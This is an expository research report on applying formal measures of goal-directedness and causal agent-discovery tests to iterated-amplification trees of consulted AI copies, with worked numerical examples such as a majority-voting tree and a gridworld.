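# Testing whether a tree of consulted copies is an agent: formal measures of goal-directedness applied to amplification

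## What a tree of consulted copies is, and what calling it an agent would mean

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer questions that a person could not answer or check alone. A person, or a model standing in for one, splits a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy of the AI system in training, and works out an answer from the replies. Each copy may split its own question in the same way and consult further copies. The result is a *tree of copies*, a question-answering system in which one human or model answers by consulting copies of itself. Each copy answers one question and is called a *member* of the tree.

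Amplification is appealing partly because each copy only does what a sensible person would do with a small question. But a large organisation can act in ways that none of its staff would choose, and perhaps a tree of copies can too. Researchers have developed formal measures of *goal-directedness*, which is how well one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a goal. Applying them to a tree requires being clear about what the tree is and what calling it an agent would mean.

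### Hugh and the machine

Paul Christiano, who devised the method, defined an ideal version of the tree in 2016. A human named Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh therefore consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

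*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) illustrates the consultation with the question of which of two transit system designs is better. Hugh, at the top of the tree, asks one copy which design is more useful, another which costs less in total, and a third what risks each carries. The copy asked about cost consults its own copies about construction costs, maintenance costs, and how to weigh money now against money later.

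An example with invented figures shows how answers pass back up the tree. The construction and maintenance members report that design A costs 500 million more to build than design B but 40 million a year less to maintain, over a 40-year life. The member asked about timing replies that future money should be discounted at 3 percent a year. The cost member then values the maintenance savings at about 925 million, subtracts the extra 500 million, and reports that A is cheaper. At 8 percent, the savings would be worth about 477 million, and the cost member would report that B is cheaper. Hugh sees none of these figures, only a one-line verdict on cost alongside verdicts on usefulness and risk, and has to decide how much each matters.

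The tree's *combining rule* is the way a member turns replies from below into the answer it passes upward. In the transit case, this rule is partly arithmetic and partly judgement, and Christiano and colleagues note that the judgement concerns values as well as facts.

The ideal tree has no bottom level, which is harmless only if the questions get easier on the way down. If Hugh answers what he can and sends down only simpler questions, he gets replies after finitely many steps. If he passes every question on unchanged and repeats the reply, the definition fails to pick out an answer, because any reply from the machine would match Hugh's. Any tree that someone could build is finite. It has a set number of levels, each member may ask a set number of questions, and the bottom members answer unaided. Even a tree with ten levels and ten questions per member has about 1.1 billion members. The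 example tree in the later calculations is far smaller, with 243 copies at the bottom and majority voting above them.

Members can be people or models. Nobody can copy a person, so a tree with human members is either a thought experiment or a team of different people standing in for copies. Model members are true copies, the same network run again on a different question, but they only approximate the human they imitate, and errors can build up with depth. Christiano and colleagues saw accuracy drop slightly from one level to the next, because a right answer higher up depends on several right answers below. A tree of models is much more practical to test, because the tester can record every exchange, run a question again, and alter one reply while holding the others fixed.

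### Amplification, distillation and intent

*Amplification* builds the tree. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. *Distillation* compresses the tree by training M to imitate the answers of Amp(M) using a fraction of the computation. The improved M then serves in the next round of amplification. In each round the human consults M only one level down, but M has learned from a human who consulted an earlier M, so each round adds a level to the tree that M imitates. If all goes well, according to Christiano and colleagues, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the human.

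In their own small experiments, they trained a model on five algorithmic puzzles, using a hand-written program instead of a human to split up the questions. For example, the program split the question of where an item lands after 32 rounds of a fixed shuffle into two steps, first finding where it lands after 16 rounds and then where it lands after 16 more from that position. The model learned the puzzles almost as quickly as one trained directly on the correct answers. They acknowledge that this doesn't show whether people can split up messy real questions.

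Distillation also discards the tree. The model learns the tree's answers, but Christiano and colleagues expect that its internal procedure will generally not mirror the structure that produced them. A distilled model has no members, so tests that compare a tree with its members have to run on the amplified system.

The safety argument works by induction. As Ajeya Cotra summarizes it in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, the process starts with an aligned assistant, meaning one that tries to do what its human overseer wants. Amplification must preserve that property when many copies of the assistant work together, and distillation must preserve it when a new model learns to imitate them. If both steps succeed in every round, the final system still tries to do what the overseer wants, however capable it has become. Cotra is hopeful about amplification because each copy still acts as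 a human assistant would in each of its decisions.

That argument draws a conclusion about the tree from a premise about its members. In its favour, Christiano and colleagues observe that the copies bring no office politics or conflicting preferences, since training shapes all of them solely to solve the problem in front of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the scheme, argues that if a tree is much cleverer than any of its members, much of its ability must come from how they interact, and that such interaction might also make the tree uncontrollable even if each member is controllable. Neither argument seems decisive. Both leave room for a *foreign goal*, one that predicts the behaviour of the whole tree but not that of any member alone, and whether a given tree has one is at least partly an empirical question.

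### Three stances and three descriptions

An empirical test needs an account of what it means to have a goal. A natural starting point is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which describes three ways an opponent might try to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. From the *physical stance*, the opponent works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, which would succeed in principle but take an absurd amount of calculation. From the *design stance*, the opponent assumes that every functional part will do its job and works out what the program will do. From the *intentional stance*, the opponent treats the computer as having goals, such as checkmate, and information about the board, and asks which move would be most rational.

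Dennett expected the intentional stance to be useful when there is reason to think the system is well designed for its goals and when predicting its behavior from the other stances is impractical. The choice of stance is pragmatic, so an opponent, a programmer and a repairer can each take a different one toward the same computer without contradiction. None of them has to settle whether it "really" has desires.

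Dennett was writing about single systems. Applying his idea to a tree of copies is a further step, and it gives three rival descriptions. The cost branch of the transit example, itself a small tree, illustrates all three.

- A *mechanical description* is a direct rule from inputs to outputs that mentions no goal. For the cost tree: multiply the yearly saving on upkeep by 23.1, and name the design that is dearer to build if the product exceeds its extra building cost.
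- A *member-level description* models the tree as its members plus the combining rule. It covers what each of the four members does with its question, and how the cost member puts the other three replies together.
- An *agent-level description* models the whole tree as one agent choosing its answers to serve a goal. Here the goal might be to keep the city's spending over 40 years, with later money discounted, as low as possible.

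The member-level description can include goals too, since Hugh is a person and the obvious way to predict a person is to ask what he wants and what he knows. But it assigns goals to each member separately, while the agent-level description assigns them to the tree as a whole.

An agent-level description of the tree may be worth having even for someone who has a transcript of every exchange in it. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) summarises an argument for this kind of description from Dennett's later work. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. They would not need to mention beliefs or desires, but they would miss a pattern that is objectively there in human behaviour. Likewise, complete knowledge of the members would not show that the tree lacks a goal of its own.

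Goal-directedness comes in degrees. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that the usual way to measure it in such agents is to score an agent's actions against a candidate goal, often by comparing them with an optimal agent's. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected, in a comment on jbkjr's essay, that a goal may fit everything a system has done so far, but that alone gives no reason to expect it to fit in circumstances nobody has observed. Arguments about AI risk are mostly about such circumstances. jbkjr answered that one can also demand good predictions in new situations, though this requires further assumptions about how the system works inside, and Shah agreed. A long record of sensible answers from a tree of copies is therefore rather weak evidence about how it will answer the first strange question. Tests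 that deliberately change the tree's circumstances should count for more.

### Causes, decisions and utilities on a small graph

Causal models are the standard tool for reasoning about such changes. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, introduce theirs with a mouse on a strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The graph is short:

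D → X → U

Each letter is a *variable*, a feature of the situation that can take different values. D is the mouse's choice, X is the square where it ends up, and U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not. An *arrow* from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. No arrow runs from D to U because the mouse's choice affects U only through X. D is a *decision*, a variable that an agent sets, and U is a *utility*, a variable that the agent tries to maximize on average.

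An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, overriding its normal causes. If an experimenter lifts the mouse onto the left-hand square, X is "left" whatever the mouse chose. The chance of cheese falls to 0.1, but D doesn't change because it is upstream of X.

Without any intervention, the mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 by choosing right, and 0.30 by choosing left. Suppose the experimenter permanently changes how the cheese is placed, so that it is on the right only one time in ten, and the mouse discovers this over many trials. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that is trying to get the cheese will change its *decision rule*, the mapping from what it observes to what it does. A lasting change that the system can learn about and adapt to is a *mechanism intervention*. Kenton and colleagues use such interventions to define an agent. Roughly,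 a system is an agent if it would change its decision rule once its actions came to have different effects. They contrast the mouse with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

The same vocabulary distinguishes the three descriptions of the cost tree. An agent-level graph has a single decision, the tree's answer, with an arrow to the design the city builds and another from that design to the city's spending. A member-level graph replaces that decision with four variables, with arrows from the construction, maintenance and timing members to the cost member. Suppose the city council starts building whichever design the tree advises against, and the tree is told. If the tree as a whole is steering the city toward low spending, it should start naming the more expensive design. The mechanical rule predicts no change, and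 so does the member-level description if the members simply answer what they are asked.

### When the agent-level description earns its place

Finding a goal that fits the tree is too easy a test of agency, because some goal always fits. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, point out that anything counts as an agent if its utility is constant, since every action then serves that utility equally well. Such a description makes no false predictions only because it doesn't predict which action the system will take.

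Their own standard is behavioural, and counts a group as a collective agent when one can successfully predict what it does by viewing its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. A tree of copies needs a harder test, because a description of its members is already available and may predict its answers very well. Describing the whole tree as an agent is worthwhile if a single goal predicts its answers about as well as the members and the combining rule do, with less to specify, and still does so when someone changes the consequences of the answers or alters the members. If the goal predicts only the answers that suggested it, calling the tree an agent adds nothing.

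A composite system can pass a test of this kind for a goal that none of its parts has. Jørgensen and colleagues analyse the actor-critic design, which is common in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. The critic tries to predict the reward accurately, and the actor picks the actions that the critic rates highly. Neither part is maximising the reward itself. For a simple one-step version, they prove that a model containing a single reward-maximising agent gives the same results as the two-part model under matching interventions.

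We don't know whether trees of copies ever behave like this. Jørgensen and colleagues write that earlier formal work on individual agents does not consider collective ones, and they leave systems built from language models to future research. Nobody seems to have published a study that runs these measures on a tree of copies, though the field moves quickly and one may have gone unnoticed. The measures in the following sections come from published papers, but their application to the tree is mostly new and is based on the small example with 243 copies at the tree's bottom level.

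## Choosing the boundary, the variables and the rival descriptions

Before testing whether a tree of copies is an agent, the tester has to decide where the tree ends and its surroundings begin, which of its effects to record, and which other descriptions a goal-based description must outperform. Each decision can change the result.

### The example tree

A city often has to choose between a reversible option and a permanent one, such as leasing out a disused bus depot or selling it. For each such choice, an official, the *asker*, tosses a coin to decide which option to list first, then puts the question to a tree of copies. The member at the top, or *root*, passes the question unchanged to three copies. Each of those passes it to three more, and after five levels it reaches 3⁵ = 243 copies at the bottom.

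Only the bottom copies weigh the options. Each recommends the reversible one with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Every member above them reports whichever option at least two of its three copies recommended, and the asker follows the root's recommendation. This tree is much simpler than one a researcher working on amplification would build, because no member splits the question into easier ones.

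Suppose each of three copies recommends the reversible option with probability p. All three do so with probability p³, and exactly two with probability 3p²(1 − p). The member above them therefore recommends it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

Applying the formula five times, starting from 0.6, gives the probability at each level.

| Level | Members | Probability of recommending the reversible option |
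|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 243 | 0.600 |
| First vote | 81 | 0.648 |
| Second vote | 27 | 0.716 |
| Third vote | 9 | 0.803 |
| Fourth vote | 3 | 0.899 |
| Root | 1 | 0.972 |

Someone who questioned a single bottom copy would find it only slightly cautious, while the root appears determined to keep the city's options open. Majority voting exaggerates a lean in either direction. If the copies chose the reversible option with probability 0.4, the root would choose it with probability 0.028. If the copies had no lean, the root would have none either. Voting in stages also lets a minority win, because two votes out of three are enough at every level. If they are in the right places, 2⁵ = 32 copies can outvote the other 211.

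The effect depends on the copies making their mistakes independently, but the same model given the same question may well make the same mistake every time. If all 243 copies always agreed, and favoured the reversible option on 60 percent of questions, the root would also favour it on 60 percent, and voting would make no difference. If they all agreed on half the questions and answered independently on the rest, the root would favour the reversible option on about 79 percent.

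### Where the tree ends

Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, reported that researchers had no accepted formal way to pick out the entities in a system before asking whether they are agents, even in the simple model worlds he studied. He proposes that every part of an entity should make every other part more probable, as the front half of a living animal makes it likely that the back half is nearby.

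The whole example tree never qualifies under this rule. For a given question, at least two of the three copies under each member agree, so the third copy's vote makes no difference to what that member reports. The vote therefore makes nothing else in the tree more or less probable, and the rule excludes the copy. But the same copy's vote might decide the next question, so this seems a poor reason to exclude it.

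Kagan, Earp and colleagues note in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) that boundaries are especially fuzzy when one information-processing system operates inside another. A tree of copies is nested by design and has several plausible boundaries.

If we draw the boundary around the root alone, the system has no preference between the options, because the root follows its three reports and would recommend selling the depot if two of them did. With all 364 members inside the boundary, the system recommends the reversible option 97 percent of the time.

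It is harder to decide whether the asker belongs inside the boundary. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents working with a human user who sets the task, clarifies it and approves some of the actions, and it treats other people as part of the environment. If the asker did the opposite of what the root recommended a quarter of the time, the city would make the reversible choice only 74 percent of the time. That figure describes the system's own behaviour if the boundary includes the asker; otherwise, the tree is as consistent as before and its environment is unreliable. Including the training process could also change the verdict, because people can retrain a model that doesn't adapt by itself.

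The boundary can also be drawn inside each copy. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) repeats an example of a learning program that runs on a neural network, where either the whole network and its random number generator or only the last few layers can be counted as the agent. In the example tree, a bottom copy has a 60 percent lean if the boundary includes its random number generator. If the generator is outside the boundary, the copy is a fixed rule that turns a question and a random number into an answer.

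The sensible boundary for finding a foreign goal includes all 364 members and their random number generators. It excludes the training process, and it excludes the asker because such a goal might work against the asker's interests.

### What to record

The tester also has to choose which variables to use to describe the tree's behavior. Suppose the tester records only whether the root named the first or second option on the list. Because a coin toss sets the order of the options, the root picks the first one half the time, and the tree's choices look random. If the tester instead records whether the recommended option was reversible, the same answers show a 97 percent preference for reversible options.

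Kenton and colleagues recommend that each variable represent something that matters in itself or that an agent could use to influence something else. They also say it should be clear how to measure each variable and how to set it from outside. A variable's values should cover every possibility without overlapping, and no value of one variable should logically rule out any value of another.

That last condition matters when a tester compares goals. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine one agent that wants more bicycles in the world and another that wants fewer. If each agent had its own utility variable, the two variables would be connected logically rather than causally. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using a single variable for the number of bicycles and treating each goal as a different way of scoring it. For the example tree, the tester would use one variable for whether the city can still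 change its mind, and score it differently under each rival goal.

A *target variable* is the feature of the world that a system is tested for trying to influence. A tester can't identify a target that nobody has recorded, so what happens after the answer matters too. For instance, reversible choices come up for review, which may bring the asker back with more questions. A tree steering toward being consulted again could therefore give the same answers as one steering toward keeping the city's options open, and a tester couldn't tell them apart if the record stops at the city's choice. A fuller record would also include whether the city later reverses its choice, what that costs, and how often the asker returns.

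Kenton and colleagues found the same problem in their own method for discovering agents. The method uses experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are utilities, but the labels depend on what else is in the graph. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer is made, and it gives a correct or incorrect reading. With all three variables in the graph, the blueprint is the decision and the correctness of the reading is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if a modeller leaves out the blueprint, and the utility if the modeller leaves out the reading instead.

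They see no contradiction here. In the full graph, the thermometer's mechanism is the process that turns a blueprint into an instrument. Without the blueprint, the mechanism is the choice of which instrument to make, and somebody did make that choice. For a tree of copies, this means that if the graph omits what the tree is really steering toward, an intermediate step such as the city's choice can look like the final goal.

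### Four rival descriptions

The mechanical and member-level descriptions from the transit example also apply to the new tree. The agent-level description has to be split in two, because the tree might pursue the same goal as its members or a different one.

- The *mechanical description* is to recommend the reversible option, with a random exception on about 3 questions in 100. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, call a system described by a direct rule of this kind a *device*.
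- The *member-level description* is 243 independent copies, each with a 60 percent lean, followed by five rounds of majority voting.
- The *shared-goal description* is a single agent pursuing whatever the members pursue, perhaps more reliably than they do.
- The *foreign-goal description* is a single agent pursuing a foreign goal, such as getting the asker to come back when no copy leans toward that.

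The two agent-level descriptions are hard to separate on this tree. If a copy's 60 percent lean counts as a weak goal, the tree shares that goal and pursues it more consistently, but if the lean is noise, the tree has a preference that none of its copies has. The arithmetic is the same either way, so the choice between the descriptions depends on how well a goal has to predict a copy's answers before it counts as the copy's own.

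Both also leave out how the answer came about. *Agency in Physics* (2020) argues that descriptions of agents typically leave this out. A gas might be compressed by a person pushing a piston or by wind driving the air down a mountainside. On this view, the agent is whichever system has physical links that the description ignores. Calling the tree an agent ignores the links between the 243 votes and the recommendation, while the member-level description includes them.

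### Four standards for choosing between them

*Accuracy* cannot separate three of the descriptions, however many ordinary questions the tester asks. The mechanical description, the member-level description and the description of one agent that aims for reversible choices but errs 2.8 percent of the time all predict the reversible option with probability 0.972. Accuracy can rule out bad candidates, such as the rule "name the first option on the list", which is right half the time. It can also favour the member-level description if the tester has transcripts, because only that description predicts that the root's three reports will disagree on about 27 percent of questions.

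Another standard is *description length*. One scheme that Orseau and colleagues consider gives a description of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ before any evidence comes in. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a description that is ten bits longer starts out about a thousand times less credible. In the example tree, all the descriptions are short. If the members were language models, the member-level description would have to include the model's parameters, which may run to billions of numbers. It would include them only once because the members are copies, so a team of 243 different people would take far longer to describe.

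When descriptions are compared by length, a description of an agent can have only a limited advantage over a mechanical one. Adding a program that works out the best action for a given goal makes the agent description mechanical, so the mechanical version is longer by at most the length of that program, however complicated the behaviour is. Orseau and colleagues therefore also consider weights that take computing time into account.

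In practice, an agent-level description is often preferable because it takes less computation. Predicting one answer from the members may require running all 243 bottom copies, whereas predicting it from a goal might take a single step. Jørgensen and colleagues cite this as one reason to model a group as an agent. Another is that sometimes nobody can look inside the group or simulate how it would respond to a change.

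Under the most demanding standard, *success under intervention*, a description must still predict correctly after someone changes the system or its circumstances. Jørgensen and colleagues tried this in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers altered the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and predicted the new pollution levels from a model that treated each country as one agent. Compared with assuming that nothing would change, the model's errors were 89 percent smaller when each country used the median vote and 9 percent larger when a randomly chosen citizen decided for everybody.

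With only two options, the median vote is the majority vote, so the result is mildly encouraging for trees that use majority voting. But the simulated citizens were all maximising something, and the members of a tree might not be. The result also shows that whether an agent-level description works can depend on the combining rule.

Changing the members of the example tree lets us distinguish descriptions that we couldn't distinguish by accuracy. If someone retrains the copies to have no lean, the member-level description correctly predicts that the root will have none either. The mechanical description still predicts 97 percent, and so does an agent-level description with the old goal. An agent-level description can predict this change only if it includes a rule for translating changes in the members into changes in the one agent's goal. Jørgensen and colleagues build such a translation into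 their definition. If someone instead changes the consequences of the tree's advice, the outcome depends on whether the copies would respond, and we can't tell that from the 60 percent figure.

The standards can therefore conflict. An official who only wants to predict tomorrow's recommendation can use the mechanical rule. Someone worried about what the tree would do after a change in its members or its role should care much more about whether a description correctly predicts the effects of interventions, even if that description is long and slow to run.

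### Whether the verdict belongs to the observer

A test that depends on so many choices might seem to measure those choices rather than the tree. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a high score shows only that a system fits the framework used to model it. Several goals may predict the same behaviour well, and an approach that justifies goals by their predictions cannot justify calling one of them the real goal.

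They doubt that looking inside would help. In a small experiment, they trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that too many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The test was narrow, since it used raw weights and artificial tasks. A tree of copies also offers more to inspect, including every question and answer that passes between members. Still, the result is a reason not to expect that a goal can be read directly from a system's internals.

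When applied to a tree of copies, their most troublesome argument is about how finely to specify a goal. A tennis player may be trying to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within an hour. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. Adding a condition to a goal makes it a slightly different goal, and there is no general way to tell which of the two a system has.

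The same thing happens with the depot. The tree might favour options that are reversible, reversible within a year, or reversible at low cost. If there are ten such conditions, and a goal can require, forbid or ignore each one, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions of the goal. Many of them will fit any ordinary record equally well.

The tester can narrow down the versions of the goal in two ways. Each extra condition makes the description longer, so the tester should leave it out unless it improves the predictions. The tester can also write questions on which the versions disagree, such as a choice between a lease that would be very expensive to break and a sale of something nearly worthless. No finite set of questions will separate every version, but the tester only needs to separate those that would lead to different advice in situations that somebody cares about. The result is then that one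 goal did best out of a stated list, which is informative even though it doesn't establish *the* goal of the tree.

They also construct cases where a leading measure of goal-directedness gives odd results, but those are problems with a particular formula. Another of their worries is that the calculations soon become unmanageable when agents have to reason about each other, as when two mice compete for the same cheese. This matters less in the example tree, where questions go down and answers come up, so no copy has to guess how the others will vote. A tree that anticipated the asker's reactions would be harder to model.

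Abel and colleagues argue for a more general kind of relativity. On the account of agency they adopt, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a prior choice: where to draw the boundary, which causal variables to use, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting. Together, the four choices make up a *frame*. In the example tree, when the coin reverses the order of the options, the root usually switches from naming the first to naming the second. The tree adapts if any change of output counts as adapting, but not if the decision rule has to change, because it was favouring the reversible option all along.

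Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on the frame. Orseau and colleagues say that whether something is an agent is observer-relative, because it depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently they can apply each kind of description. Kagan and colleagues object to making agency depend on a frame at all, arguing that this would make it a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system.

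They would rather look at how the system processes information, and they propose that a system can be an agent only if its past activity changes the rules by which it transforms its inputs. The example tree fails this condition because neither its copies' lean nor its voting rule changes, however many questions it answers. But if the boundary also included a training process that learned from those answers, the enclosed system might pass. So even this condition can be applied only after someone has chosen a boundary.

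A better reply to the objection is that a verdict can be relative to a frame and still be right or wrong within it, as a measurement of a car's speed can. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, work out a strict version of this idea. They define an agent as a system together with an interpretation that assigns beliefs to the system's internal states and a goal to the system. Anyone who knows how the system works inside can check the interpretation. The beliefs can be false, but they must be consistent, changing with new information as probability theory requires, and the system's actions must be the best ones given those beliefs and that goal.

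One interpretation of the example tree is that it always knows which option is reversible and always wants the city to choose it. This interpretation fails the check because the root recommends the permanent option on about 1 question in 35. A defender could reply that the tree sometimes misreads the question, but that is a new interpretation and would need its own check. The standard is probably too strict for real systems, since Biehl and Virgo leave approximate reasoning out of their definition. Still, the example shows that an interpretation can fail even when the person testing it was free to choose it.

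The comparison with speed is limited because physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, but there is no general way to convert verdicts about agency. Abel and colleagues don't define a frame mathematically or settle how to choose one, though they suggest that predictive power might guide the choice. Causal abstraction, which links a simple causal model to a detailed one that gives the same results, offers a partial conversion between descriptions of the tree and of its members, but it doesn't determine whether the asker belongs inside the boundary.

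Testers might also try frames until one gives the verdict they want. The best protection is to fix the frame before seeing the answers, then repeat the test with other reasonable frames. Rajcic and Søgaard could probably accept this, since they agree that measures of goal-directedness can be useful tools if people state their assumptions openly and keep to suitable settings. The example tree is a very suitable setting because every vote in it is recorded.

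## Comparing an agent description with a mechanical one on observed behaviour

One way to test whether a system is an agent is to see whether a goal or a direct rule better predicts its observed behaviour. Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation of the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device, for an observer who has a record of its inputs and outputs but can't see inside it.

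Their informal examples include a falling stone, the network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo, and a thermostat. Newton's laws directly predict that the stone falls along a parabola, while someone who described it as wanting to reach the ground would still have to explain that path. A direct description of the AlphaGo network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts well. The thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature".

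### How the test works

The test needs the *likelihood* of each kind of description, which is the probability it assigns to the whole record of behaviour. Many devices and many goals are possible, so Orseau and colleagues take a weighted average of the likelihood over devices for the mechanical description and over goals for the agent description.

For devices, the observer lists possible rules for turning inputs into outputs. Each rule d gets a weight w(d) before any evidence comes in, and the weights add up to 1. The likelihood of the device description is

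M(device) = Σ w(d) × P(record | d).

For agents, the observer lists possible goals and works out which action would serve each goal best in every situation. An agent that never made mistakes would be ruled out by a single slip, so the agents in this test choose a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Suppose the record has T actions, and that each time there were A possible actions, only one of them best. If the system took the best action k times, the probability of the record for a given goal and error rate is

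(1 − ε)^k × (ε / (A − 1))^(T − k).

The observer doesn't know the error rate, so the test averages over every value from 0 to 1, treating them all as equally likely. The average has an exact formula:

k! (T − k)! / (T + 1)! × 1 / (A − 1)^(T − k).

Averaging this over the goals, using their weights, gives M(agent). If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | record) = M(agent) / (M(agent) + M(device)).

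This is the *posterior*, the probability after seeing the evidence.

People often change their minds partway through a task, so Orseau and colleagues also tried a version in which goals can switch. At step t, the agent keeps its current goal with probability t/(t + 1) and otherwise draws one afresh, so switches become rarer over time. When no switches occur, allowing for them lowers the likelihood by a factor of at most T + 1, which is a small penalty. The exact formula doesn't combine well with switching, so this version averages over 50 evenly spaced error rates instead.

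### What happened in the gridworld

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle moving around a simulated grid with walls and four balloons. The experimenters chose the triangle's moves. The candidate goals were to reach the red, green, blue or magenta balloon.

The candidate devices chose each move from what was directly in front of the triangle and the direction it had last moved. That gives 24 different contexts, and about 280 trillion possible rules with no randomness. The test also allowed for random exceptions, with separate unknown probabilities in each context. For a context that came up n times, the average over those probabilities is

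(A − 1)! × (the product of c! over all actions) / (n + A − 1)!,

where c is the number of times the system took a given action in that context. Multiplying the results for all the contexts gives the device likelihood.

The table shows *negative log-likelihoods*, which are easier to read than very small probabilities. Lower is better, and a description that scores x lower than another makes the record e^x times as probable.

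| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Taking a roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Changing balloons midway, with switching allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The results mostly match intuition. The agent description makes the straight route about 940 times as probable as the device description does. The agent description also does better on the roundabout route, which took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, because that route was hard to explain as a set of local reactions. Without the ability to switch goals, the agent description scored 92.14 on the run that changed balloons, which is worse than the device description's score.

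The wall-following result shows only that a simple rule predicts the triangle's behaviour better than a wish to reach one of the balloons does. An observer might say that the triangle wants to avoid walls, but the list of goals tested didn't include that one.

The random run is the most instructive for a tree of copies. Giving every move a probability of one quarter would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.63, better than either description, yet the test gave a 92 percent probability that the triangle was a device. The test has just two options, agent or device, so a high posterior for one may only mean that the other fit the behaviour even worse.

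### Ten answers from the example tree

The same formulas also apply to the example tree, though the calculations from here on are new to this report. Suppose the asker puts ten questions to the tree, listing the reversible option first in five and second in the other five, and the root recommends the reversible option every time. The example tree would produce such a record about three times in four.

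The first case has a single candidate goal, keeping the city's options open. There are two possible answers and the root gave the best one every time, so the agent likelihood is 10!/11! = 1/11. Predicting the answers one by one gives the same figure. An observer who doesn't know the error rate gives the first correct answer a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3, the third 3/4, and so on up to 10/11, and these ten fractions multiply to 1/11.

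The device's likelihood depends on what information its rule can use. Suppose its output is "first" or "second" and its input doesn't include which option is reversible. All ten choices then fall into a single context, in which the tree gave each answer five times, so the device's likelihood is 5! × 5!/11! = 1/2772. The posterior for the agent is 0.996.

Now suppose the device's input includes which option is reversible. There are two contexts, one for each position of the reversible option, and the tree always gave the same answer within each. Each context contributes 5!/6! = 1/6, so the likelihood is 1/36. The posterior for the agent falls to 0.766, although the tree and its answers haven't changed. The first result favoured the agent so strongly because the agent could recognise a reversible option and the device couldn't.

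The result also depends on the list of goals. If the tester includes ten equally weighted goals and only one fits, the agent's likelihood drops to roughly a tenth of its earlier value. Its posterior against the better-informed device is then about 0.25. A tester who adds goals out of caution therefore makes agency harder to detect, unless the extra goals also fit the record.

The opposite goal also fits. With only two options, an agent that wants permanent choices but picks the wrong option every time would give the same ten answers, so the formula gives it the same likelihood of 1/11. The gridworld largely avoids this problem because a triangle that misses the best move has three others to choose from, and each miss divides the likelihood by 3. For a tree with two possible answers, the tester should rule out error rates above one half.

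Averaging does handle goals that behaviour cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that contains none, so every path is equally good. Similarly, if the tree's answers could not affect its goal, both possible answers would always be equally good, and the agent description would give each a probability of one half. Its likelihood for ten answers would be only 1/1024.

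Allowing every possible goal creates a more serious problem. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved that any behaviour without randomness is the uniquely best way to pursue some goal, given suitable beliefs. For example, the system could believe that it will fail unless it acts exactly as it does. If every behaviour could be an agent's, behaviour alone cannot distinguish agents from other systems. Simon McGregor also helped design the 2018 test, and he and his co-authors present the result as a challenge to that kind of test.

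The test can still work if the observer gives contrived goals less weight. A goal of giving these ten answers in this order takes about ten bits to write down. If the weight halves with each bit, that goal starts with a weight of about one in a thousand. But then the result depends on the weights as well as the behaviour. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't determine which of the permissible goals is the most natural.

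### Adding the members as a third rival

The two-way test leaves out a description of the tree in terms of its members, which should matter most to anyone testing trees. Orseau and colleagues tried the test only on a triangle on a grid, which has no obvious members to describe.

Suppose the tester has questioned single copies and knows that each recommends the reversible option 60 percent of the time. Under the member-level description, the root then recommends that option with probability 0.9715, and the likelihood of ten such recommendations in a row is 0.9715^10 = 0.749. If the member-level, agent and better-informed device descriptions start out equally probable, their posteriors are 0.86, 0.10 and 0.03. The agent description is still about three times as probable as the device description, as before, but both have lost most of their probability to the member-level description.

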